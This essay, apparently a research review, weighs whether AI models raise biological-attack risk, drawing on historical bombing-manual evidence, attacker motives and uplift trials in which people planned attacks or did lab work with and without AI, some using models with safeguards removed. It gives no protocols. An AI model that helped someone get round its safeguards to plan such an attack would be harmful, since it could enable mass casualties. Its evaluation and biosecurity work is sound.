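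The US Department of Justice's resulting report to Congress (1997) shows that the internet had not made any secret information public. Investigators found more than 110 texts on a single website, but they also found at least 50 publications largely about making weapons in the Library of Congress, where anyone could read and copy them. Most online instructions would therefore have failed the substitution test.

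People did use them, though. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that suspects had got from the internet. A suspect in Kansas admitted copying a device from a description in a popular magazine. Associates of the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 also had manuals. In many cases the department could show only that suspects had a text, and inferred that they had used it. It could not show that they would have failed without it.

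In other cases the instructions were not enough. Two boys aged 11 and 14 followed instructions from the internet and were badly burned. Four members of a Minnesota tax protest group learned how to make ricin from a mail-order pamphlet, but the FBI arrested them while they were still choosing a target. The government had counted about 117 threats to set off a nuclear device since 1970, and roughly half came with material from public sources, including thrillers. But the department knew of no working device that anyone had built from published information.

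Ordinary bombs and nuclear weapons fit the two versions of the chain example fairly well. With an ordinary bomb, the other conditions are easier to meet, so instructions can make a real difference. With a nuclear weapon, the lack of fissile material keeps the overall chance of success near zero however much the plotters have read. The dispute over biological weapons is largely about where they fall between these two.

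Nobody knows how many bombings the texts caused. Incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the FBI survey that found this did not relate the rise to the spread of instructions. Few homes were online by 1994 anyway. The US Department of Justice still expected published instructions to keep playing "a significant role" in terrorism, and it supported a slightly modified version of Feinstein's proposal.

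According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a law Congress passed in 1999 sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for some people who teach or distribute information about explosives or weapons of mass destruction. It applies only if they intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or know that a particular recipient plans to use it for one. Someone who posts a manual publicly without such intent or knowledge does not break this law. The constitutional protection of free speech made a much broader ban difficult.

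Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) compares that dispute with the one about AI and says the law seemingly wasn't very effective. The article gives no figures, and because the law didn't restrict general publication, we can't learn much from it about what would have happened if the texts had disappeared.

The political scientist Michael Kenney provides better evidence on what manuals can teach. He spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing Islamic militants and the officials who pursued them. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) disputes the common belief that terrorists can train online without camps or practical experience. He distinguishes abstract technical knowledge, which a manual can convey, from practical know-how, which people get only by doing something repeatedly.

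*Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010) compares two British plots. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were better educated than the petty criminals who bombed London's transport network in 2005, but less skilled with bombs. The 2005 attack killed 56 people. Two of its bombers had trained in Pakistan, and all of them knew the country they were attacking. The Madrid bombers of 2004 also relied on local knowledge, and on contacts from the drug trade.

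Practice also exposes people to the police. Kenney found that some trainers let students fire weapons or set off bombs only on the last day, which kept the training secret but left the students with little experience. Inexperienced plotters make mistakes that an alert officer can notice. An open-weight model could let a group talk to fewer outsiders, but its members would still have to practise somewhere. However, a model might also help them correct their mistakes, and none of the militants Kenney studied had a manual that could do that.

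### How many people could already do it?

If lack of skill is what prevents biological attacks, the number of people who already have the skill matters. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide (plausible range 23,000 to 405,000) have the ability and the money to engineer a virus and could get past the practical obstacles that arise outside a laboratory study.

Olvera reports two experts' estimates for the United States alone. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many if companies are included. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because they differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

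Still, what we can infer from the rarity of attacks depends on which estimate is right. If tens of thousands of people could do this and almost none have tried, lack of knowledge can't be what restrains them. They presumably don't want to, or have too much to lose. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* wrote that people "apparently aren't doing it" and expected this to continue after models improved. But if Montague is right and only a few dozen people have the ability, we can infer hardly anything about motive, because a group that small would probably have carried out no attacks even if its members were somewhat more murderous than average.

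Olvera thinks a lack of motive explains much of why attackers don't use disease. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and can't easily protect their own side without giving the plan away. AI also makes bombings easier to plan, so someone who already prefers bombs has no new reason to switch to disease. None of this would deter someone who, like Aum's founder, hopes for a catastrophe.

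In Righetti's model, biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience are the group most likely to try to cause an epidemic, but only about three in ten million of them would try in a given year. Even if all 89,000 capable people were that likely to try, there would be an attempt about once in 37 years, so the model roughly predicts a long run without attacks.

Even if few people want to carry out an attack, the risk can still grow as more people become able to. Righetti estimates that if AI both taught laboratory skills and helped with planning, the number of capable people would rise to about 981,000 (range 206,000 to 4.87 million). If the newcomers were as willing as those who already had the skill, attempts would increase elevenfold. Righetti assumes they would be less willing than trained biologists, but also that AI would double their current willingness.

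The restraint of today's experts could just as easily be a poor guide to how other people would behave with the same abilities. Years of training leave most scientists with a career and colleagues they would not want to lose, and someone who has neither may be more dangerous. Righetti rates the public evidence about willingness to attack as low and notes that experts disagree about it, although national security agencies may have private data.

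## Will future attackers resemble past ones?

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics early, thinks the low death tolls of past attacks are a poor guide to the future because he expects future attackers to be unlike past ones. The title of his essay, *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023), uses a machine learning term for cases unlike anything in the data a system learned from.

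### An attacker who would not bother with a small attack

Kaufman thinks we are heading for a time when an individual or small group could kill everyone, and he admits that this is a strong claim. He agrees with sceptics that even the September 11 attacks killed far fewer people than the worst dam failures and pandemics, and that no individual or small group has killed more than five people with a biological attack.

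Part of Kaufman's reason is that starting a catastrophic pandemic takes less knowledge, talent, motivation and money than it used to. He imagines an attacker getting help from an open model that has had its safeguards removed and is much stronger than any that existed in 2023. He thinks the number of graduate students with the necessary ability was rising quickly even without language models.

Terrorists mostly use violence as a political tool. Kaufman has in mind people who sincerely believe the world would be better without humans, perhaps because of what we do to animals and nature, or because they care about preventing suffering above everything else. They would think it wrong to kill a hundred people, because that would cause suffering without bringing their goal any closer. They become dangerous only once killing everyone looks achievable.

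Most arguments about AI and terrorism are about *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Kaufman argues that the number of attempts, *N*, depends on *p* and on the possible death toll, because some people would not attempt an attack while success looked remote but would once it no longer did. Databases of past attacks would therefore omit these people, however many there were.

Kaufman accepts that people who would welcome human extinction are uncommon, and that even most radical environmentalists would see it as a disaster. But he thinks the belief is disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people who trust moral calculations, and that some of them could work carefully in secret for years. He gives no data for this, and neither did two readers who discussed it. One concluded that the spread of strict utilitarianism (the view that we should do whatever produces the most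 good overall) might itself be a danger. The other replied that people who reason precisely about ethics are pretty consistently against extinction.

The argument is also hard to test. If these people would never commit a small attack, we should expect to find no small attacks by them whether or not they exist.

### Does anyone want to kill everybody?

Kaufman's harshest critic in the online discussion thought the essay distorted the threat badly enough to misdirect resources. The critic argued that Kaufman treated large attacks and universal death as the same thing, without showing that any disease could kill everyone or that anybody could design one. The critic also suspected that extinction was getting attention because it is dramatic, and asked why a disease that killed 95% of people, or even 5%, wouldn't be bad enough to worry about.

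Kaufman conceded that he had been slightly sloppy in using "extinction" to include the collapse of civilisation. He agreed that smaller catastrophes were worth preventing and pointed out that his proposed defences would help against those too. He said the essay didn't try to show that such a disease was possible, because making the full case in public could help an attacker. Instead he relied on Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who he said believed it could be done. When the critic asked how Esvelt's peers reacted, Kaufman said he didn't know, but guessed that they were generally much less concerned because they had spent their careers thinking about natural diseases.

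Withholding the evidence is reasonable if Kaufman is right, but everyone else then has to choose which expert to trust. Kaufman accepted that people who distrust experts who keep their reasons secret should end up much more sceptical than he was. Hearing about Esvelt's opinion made the critic a little more nervous but still doubtful, because in their experience everything looks easy until someone tries it.

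For the risk of mass-casualty attacks, whether anyone would try to kill everybody may matter more than whether they could succeed. An attempt that killed one person in a thousand would still kill about eight million people.

The critic called Kaufman's account of motive a just-so story, arguing that an environmentalist would worry about the disease spreading to other species and might be satisfied with far fewer deaths than Kaufman assumed. Kaufman replied that the easiest person with that motive to imagine was someone who would rather end humanity than let suffering spread beyond Earth. This makes the motive conceivable but doesn't show how many people have it. Another commenter, who shared some of the critic's doubts, thought motive was the easiest of the scenario's conditions to meet and warned sceptics not to rely on its absence.

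The philosopher Toby Ord has made a broader version of the argument, in which the motive can be anything malign. The more people can use a technique, the likelier it is that at least one of them will want to misuse it. Ord's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, which he describes as seeking the destruction of humanity. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, says this is simply false. (Its founder's hope of hastening Armageddon doesn't settle the matter, because someone can long for a terrible war and expect his followers to survive it.)

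Thorstad also cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, which lists the idea that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks as one of the field's "myths". Their view fits the record of terrorists in general well, but it doesn't fit Aum, which attempted several biological attacks and wanted many deaths, even if it didn't want everyone dead. So a weaker form of Ord's argument still holds, in which a few people want a very large attack and hardly anyone is known to want extinction.

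Thorstad's main complaint is that Ord asks what will happen when such people can start a pandemic but doesn't show that they will soon be able to. One commenter replied that nobody could have empirical evidence about amateur biology in 2085, because it hasn't happened yet. That is true, but reassuring predictions lack that evidence too.

### Skill and the wish to kill

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI could make a familiar kind of would-be attacker more dangerous. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he suggests that people who are able to kill on a large scale may be less likely to want to. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give such loners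 an expert's ability without an expert's reasons for restraint.

Suppose a country has 100 million adults. Ten thousand of them could carry out a biological attack, and a thousand want to kill as many people as possible. (These numbers are invented.) If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is

1,000 × 10,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.1

Suppose 1,000 adults want to carry out a mass-casualty attack and one adult in 10,000 is able to. If capable people are as likely as others to want to, the expected number of people who are both willing and able is about 0.1. If they are only a tenth as likely, it is about 0.01. A tool that made every adult capable would raise that number to 1,000 in either case. The number of capable people would grow 10,000-fold, but in the second case the number of dangerous people would grow 100,000-fold. A real tool would have a far smaller effect,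 but in the same direction. If skilled people are more restrained than others today, the increase in capable people understates the increase in dangerous ones.

Amodei's examples of people who had both ability and motive include Bruce Ivins and the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs. These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. But Amodei also acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, in a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and the studies of jihadists and their engineering degrees agree. A negative correlation between ability and motive is therefore doubtful for education in general, though more plausible for advanced biology, which hardly any known terrorist has studied.

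Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This is the best evidence for restraint among biologists. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that most people don't want to do terrorism because "they're busy".

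But this evidence is weaker if AI extends the ability to a much larger group. Suppose 10,000 people a year earned these doctorates over 25 years and none of them ever tried a biological attack. Adding up each person's years since graduation gives about 3.25 million person-years without an attempt. By a standard statistical rule, the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by that number, or about one attempt per million people per year. If 50 million people then gained the same ability, and were no more violent than the biologists, the upper limit would be about 50 attempts a year.

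The true rate could be far below the limit, and Righetti's estimate for trained biologists was about a third of that limit. But many of these graduates couldn't have carried out an attack anyway, so the lack of attacks by them is weaker evidence than the calculation implies. Even a record of no attacks by experts can't rule out frequent attempts by a much larger population.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that bad actors may not use a capability even if they have it. He says that diseases are hard to control, as Olvera also noted, and don't suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. The work might also take months, and most disturbed people lack the patience for that. But he calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change for any reason and a rare motive only has to appear once. He adds that ideological terrorists, such as the September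 11 hijackers, are often willing to spend a long time preparing.

The hijackers show that terrorists can be both patient and intent on killing thousands. But they chose a method they could expect to work, so they are less useful as evidence that patient terrorists would choose disease. Amodei himself would bet against biological attacks beginning as soon as they become widely possible. He worries about the risk adding up across millions of people over several years.

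### Imitation and publicity

Even if few people want to carry out a biological attack now, more could want to in the future. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests that a few early incidents of AI-assisted bioterrorism with heavy media coverage might lead others to copy them, as has happened with mass shootings in the United States. Greenblatt acknowledges that discussing this possibility in public might make it slightly more likely.

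One reader objected that terrorists had ignored plenty of easier opportunities. The security expert Bruce Schneier once held a contest for movie plots in which terrorists do great damage with few resources. It produced many ideas, but the reader saw no sign of terrorists trying to maximise damage in this way. Greenblatt agreed that the scarcity of potential attackers reduces the risk substantially, but thought it hard to be confident that nobody would make even a slightly competent attempt.

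There is good evidence that mass killers imitate each other. The Polarization and Extremism Research and Innovation Lab's *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026) counts 210 plots and attacks in 33 countries since 2014 linked to what the lab calls nihilistic violent extremism. In 131 of them (62%), the perpetrators had praised or copied an earlier attacker. They wrote tributes, wore similar clothes or put killers' names on their weapons. The 1999 Columbine school shooting came up in 88 cases, although many of these perpetrators weren't born when it happened.

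Some of that 62% probably reflects how researchers find the cases, since they identify members of this subculture partly by their admiration for killers. A person can also praise an earlier killer without having needed the example. Individual histories are more convincing evidence of influence. *True Crime Community*, a 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, links three American school attackers. The first posted a last photo before her attack in December 2024, and an account connected to the second told her to livestream the attack. The second attacked his own school the next month. The third, who injured two students in September 2025, had tried to recreate one of the first attacker's pictures and had dressed like one of the Columbine killers.

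All three belonged to an online fandom that calls itself the True Crime Community, whose members treat killers as tragic celebrities. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, classifies the fandom as a subculture of nihilistic violence, which comes from hatred of humanity and has no ideological aim. ISD's *Beyond Extremism* (2026) describes such communities as supporting violence for its own sake.

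PERIL's count of plots and attacks rose from 8 in 2023 to 24 in 2024, 36 in 2025 and 69 in 2026 up to mid-November. An April 2026 update to ISD's *How the true crime community generates its own killers* reported no attacks by members of the fandom so far that year. But between August and October, there were at least 22 attacks in 15 countries outside the United States, according to ISD's *How the true crime community is fueling a global school violence crisis* (2026). There were three in the same months of 2025.

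Better reporting may account for some of the rise, and ISD found no apparent increase in the United States. ISD's *TikTok and the mainstreaming of the True Crime Community* (2026) notes that the rise in attacks coincided with the fandom's move from Tumblr to TikTok, where more people see its material. The timing alone doesn't prove that the move caused the attacks. But if the counts are even roughly right, the number of people willing to kill strangers in this way grew severalfold in three years, with no new weapon to explain it. A forecast that assumes willingness stays constant while AI improves could therefore be badly wrong.

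These people sound somewhat like the attackers Kaufman fears. ISD's *Terror without ideology* (2025) quotes "War Against Humanity", the purported manifesto of the first girl in the chain. She killed two people. The 108 attacks that PERIL counts as carried out killed 228, an average of about two per attack.

These attackers do not seem to want as many deaths as possible, since we would then expect more of them to put effort into something deadlier. ISD describes the violence as a way to express emotions and gain notoriety or acceptance in a group. It also says that having no ideology can shorten the time between joining a community and attacking, because attackers don't have to learn a doctrine or plan anything complicated. The perpetrators are very young, with a median age of 18 in the United States and 16 elsewhere, according to PERIL. Impulsive teenagers who want an audience are unlikely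 to carry out months of secret laboratory work, whatever advice is available to them.

Imitation may also keep attackers using simple weapons. Someone who wants to resemble the Columbine killers will want a gun and similar clothes, and a biological attack offers neither the look nor the immediate audience. Greenblatt's scenario would begin only after somebody had carried out a biological attack that others admired, which nobody has done so far. The first such attack would therefore be more dangerous than its own death toll suggests, because it could inspire imitators.

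### Outsiders, insiders and institutions

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, argued in 2022 that the way terrorists innovated in the last 40 years of the twentieth century is a poor guide to the future of bioterrorism in particular. States and small scientific elites controlled most dangerous technology in that century. Companies now drive progress in biology, and the tools have become cheaper and easier to use, as computers did.

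Cronin agreed with Kaufman about the past but expected different attackers. She thought that amateurs lacked the tacit knowledge to pose a serious threat and that known terrorist groups had become less dangerous in this area. She worried most about trained insiders, irresponsible experimenters and groups that states secretly support. She wrote before capable chatbots existed, so she may have underestimated what amateurs could learn. But her evidence concerns access to tools, and that access had already widened a great deal by 2022 without leading to a deadlier attack than the anthrax letters.

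Kaufman's critics also thought he was worried about the wrong people. One pointed out that, according to the official account, a government scientist who worked on defending against biological attacks sent those letters, so it was strange to worry more about untrained people with chatbots. Kaufman agreed that experts with access to top laboratories were the bigger danger in 2023, but he feared this would change, because the ability to do biology was spreading quickly while the number of people in top laboratories stayed roughly constant. He also thought that work on insider threats was valuable, and that early detection and better protective equipment would help defend against any attacker.

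In early 2026, most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were still more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. They thought AI was more likely to help a disgruntled virologist succeed than to give a random violent person a virologist's abilities. If they are right, the pool of potential attackers that matters is much smaller than the one Amodei describes, but the people in it need an AI model to remove fewer obstacles.

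The harshest critic went further and argued that a large institution is far more likely than a small cell to kill millions of people, deliberately or by accident. A lack of information and expertise may be a serious obstacle for a cult, but a government can hire people who have both. Restricting open models would therefore do little to reduce the danger from large institutions, even if that danger is the greatest. It could do more to reduce the danger from individuals and small groups, who can't hire a team and may be afraid to ask a closed service for help.

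## How much does AI help people with dangerous biology?

RAND and OpenAI published two of the first controlled studies of this question in 2024. Both compared people who had access to AI with people who had only the internet, and neither found that AI helped significantly.

RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack on paper, and experts judged whether the plans were viable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier studies before reporting a much larger new one. It gives RAND's result as *p* = 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between teams with and without it 64% of the time. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students, some with GPT-4 and some without. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88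 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made.

These studies are now mostly of historical interest. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and the other study tested GPT-4, which is just as old. Both studies were also small enough that they could have missed a modest effect.

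### Answering questions and writing plans

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with the models of 2025. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult written and computer-based problems from eight sets of biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it. Those with AI could consult several leading models and check one against another.

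Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. This is strong evidence of a real effect, but accuracy rose only from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong. On one of the eight sets, AI didn't help.

Zhang and colleagues could compare the novices with experts on four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't mean that the novices had become as capable as experts. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. The novices' scores therefore largely reflected the models' ability to answer the questions, with some loss because the novices couldn't always tell which answers to trust. About 90% of participants said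 that safeguards had given them little trouble.

People writing a whole attack plan have to work out for themselves which questions to ask. In the largest study of this kind, Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, asked 527 people to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks on paper, using a model that Amazon had not yet released. For chemistry, biology and radiation, participants needed at least one relevant university-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. Some planned for six hours with only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then spent four hours the next day revising it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

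The model gave no material uplift in biology. It did in the radiological domain, where people who had it from the start wrote technically better plans. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and a repeat of the test found that the uplift had fallen below the threshold. (Only the retraining, not the filters, would have carried over to an open release.)

But the bar for "material" uplift was high. A gain had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Technical experts put the average chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%. Even if they had given the plans written without AI no chance, the gain would have been 2.6 percentage points, and the standard required ten. The biological plans therefore could not have met the standard on this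 important measure, even if AI had doubled the chance from 1.3% to 2.6%. They could still have qualified on other measures, such as accuracy and completeness, but did not, so the result is moderately reassuring about that model.

The grades are partly guesswork, since nobody carried out the plans. Specialists in terrorism and policing estimated a 19.6% chance of mass casualties from the same biological plans, more than seven times the technical experts' estimate.

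Anthropic has reported larger gains from its own models. In a 2025 trial, it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the control group had only basic internet resources, the others also had Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Gupta and colleagues, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. With such small groups, a couple of unusually able people could account for much of the difference.

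Anthropic has also tested trained biologists. In a written task on reconstructing a virus, people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In April 2026, Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. Biologists with AI scored 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The gain was statistically significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

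It is hard to say how much closer to an attack someone is with a plan that scores 0.64 than with one that scores 0.37. If every step has to be right, a plan that is two-thirds correct fails, as does one that is one-third correct. But people who see a plan fail can correct it, and they have fewer mistakes to find if they start with the better one.

The written studies don't all agree. Participants in Anthropic's first trial had more time than those in Amazon's, and they used a model without safeguards. The two companies also used different models and scoring methods. Any of these differences could explain why only one trial found a clear gain in biology.

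### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site describes it as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology. The full results are in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

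The study had 153 participants, recruited around Boston, who had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject. From June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. After everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

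The five tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do, choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work themselves. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed their results didn't know who had used AI.

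The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including new ones released during the trial. These models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. In this respect the participants were more like users of an open-weight model than ordinary customers of a closed service.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI making novices much less likely to succeed or more than doubling their chances.

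There were some signs that AI helped with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when all participants were counted. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (*p* = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). But the researchers compared several tasks in two ways, so one result at this level could easily be due to chance.

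After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true ratio if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. This includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect, but the probability of some benefit under the model is 85.5%.

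Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group had completed the step. This suggests that AI helped people get started, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The steps come in sequence, so a few people who start a task sooner and get further will raise the figures for many steps at once.

If participants became 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of the three core tasks, and success at each were independent of the others, they would be 2.9 times as likely to complete all three (1.42³). Small improvements are worrying because they can multiply this way, but the trial gives little sign of it. The same statistical model estimates that participants were only 1.32 times as likely to complete all three tasks with AI. One likely reason is that people who are good at one task tend to be good at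 the others. Another is that more than half of the participants could already grow cells without AI, which left less room for improvement on that task.

The internet group's results are also evidence against the view that tacit knowledge is an almost complete barrier. More than half of these novices learned to grow cells without a teacher, although biologists usually learn this from a mentor. Experts' warnings about how long practical skills take to learn would have led most people to expect fewer successes. Five novices completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks without AI, but they had not built a virus from start to finish, because the tasks were separate and one was simplified.

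### What a null result can rule out

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to complete the core tasks (18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group). About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large 90% of the time. With so few successes, a study of the same size provides much less evidence. The later rows below use their calculations based on the internet group's actual results.

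| True success rate with the internet | True success rate with AI | Chance that the trial detects the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | About 90% |
| 6.6% | 17.4% | 73% |
| 6.6% | 12.3% | 36% |

In the bottom row, AI nearly doubles the number of people who succeed, yet the trial would fail to detect this almost two times in three. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times this trial's actual size, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the AI group would have done slightly better than the other group.

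The trial is good evidence against very large effects. If the models of mid-2025 had enabled a third or half of novices to finish the core tasks, far more than four people in the AI group would have done so. The trial doesn't establish whether those models left the success rate unchanged or doubled it.

Smaller wet-lab studies can rule out even less. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot study with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done wet-lab work. Five had an AI reasoning model and the internet, and five had only the internet. They tried to get a common laboratory bacterium to produce a harmless protein. The AI group tended to do better, but with five people in each group, even four successes against one would give a *p*-value of about 0.2. The study was more useful for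 showing how hard such experiments are to run. Anthropic's 2025 wet-lab test found no evidence of uplift, but it had only eight participants and is about as uninformative.

Written studies have the same problem when the task is too hard. For example, in a small trial comparing Reflection's open model with a Chinese one, most participants in both groups scored zero (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

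### Why good answers didn't lead to finished work

AI produced a fourfold gain on written problems and a gain of perhaps 1.4 times in the laboratory, even though the two studies used some of the same models. These results are compatible because laboratory work takes more than giving the right answer, which is all a written problem requires. A person in the laboratory has to notice that they need the answer, ask for it, recognise whether it is right, carry it out by hand and then do the same for the next step.

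Questions in biology tests are also easier for a model than the questions beginners ask, because experts write them with the correct technical terms and the relevant facts. Hong and colleagues think novices may not have known what to ask next or noticed when an answer was wrong. The trial didn't show that practice with the models solved this. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though that is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong.

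The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches things that written advice doesn't. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that a lack of practical skill was only part of the obstacle and that better models might still help. With other researchers at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a task that began with a design decision, which participants could make entirely on a computer.

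Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for this task, and 12 finished it. The reanalysis found that only 29 had a design that could have worked in their last attempt, so the success rate among people with a workable design was 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, which implied a success rate of 21% and suggested that the other 44 had failed at the laboratory bench. But the notebooks showed that many people had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

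The models had frequently given wrong advice at this stage. If all 60 people had started with a workable design and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose a workable design may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it means that some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill were due to bad advice, which better models can fix.

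### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and cope better with badly worded questions. This removes one reason novices with AI did so poorly in 2025. It doesn't improve anyone's manual skill in the lab, and nobody knows how many of the 25 hypothetical finishers would have completed the other tasks.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full trial with 2026 models, so we have to rely on less direct evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a test in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, including the ambiguous results that earlier tests tended to leave out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas. The test has no human participants,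 so it doesn't show how much a beginner would gain from a model's help.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Before the 2025 trial's results were out, the median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. After learning the true figures, respondents didn't expect much change. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

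These later forecasts seem too low. The respondents had just seen how badly they had overestimated AI, which may have made them too cautious, and they made their predictions before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure on one task came from errors that newer models no longer make. But higher forecasts could repeat the original mistake, and fixing one task won't raise the overall success rate much if people then get stuck on another.

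The 2025 result is probably out of date for open-weight models too, because the leading ones today probably give better advice than the trial's participants had. If open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, as Mozilla's figure suggests, they had caught up with the models used in the trial by early 2026. That figure is for general ability, and the gap in biology may be larger or smaller.

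### People who already know some biology

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This would fit the biosecurity experts' worry about disgruntled virologists.

The evidence that AI helps experts more than novices is suggestive but thin. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than three times as many points for accuracy as students did, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2026 study, biologists did significantly better with AI, but no novices did the same task, so we can't tell who gains more. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience of biology changed how much AI helped people grow cells (*p* = 0.27), but they had excluded everyone with more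 than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, so all their participants were beginners.

Gupta and colleagues left out people with more training because, they argue, such people can plan or carry out an attack without AI, and companies want to know whether a model gives new people the ability to attack. But some of Righetti's experts thought that biologists struggle outside their own field. If so, many trained people are missing a few particular skills, and a model that supplies those could make more difference to them than to someone who is missing nearly everything.

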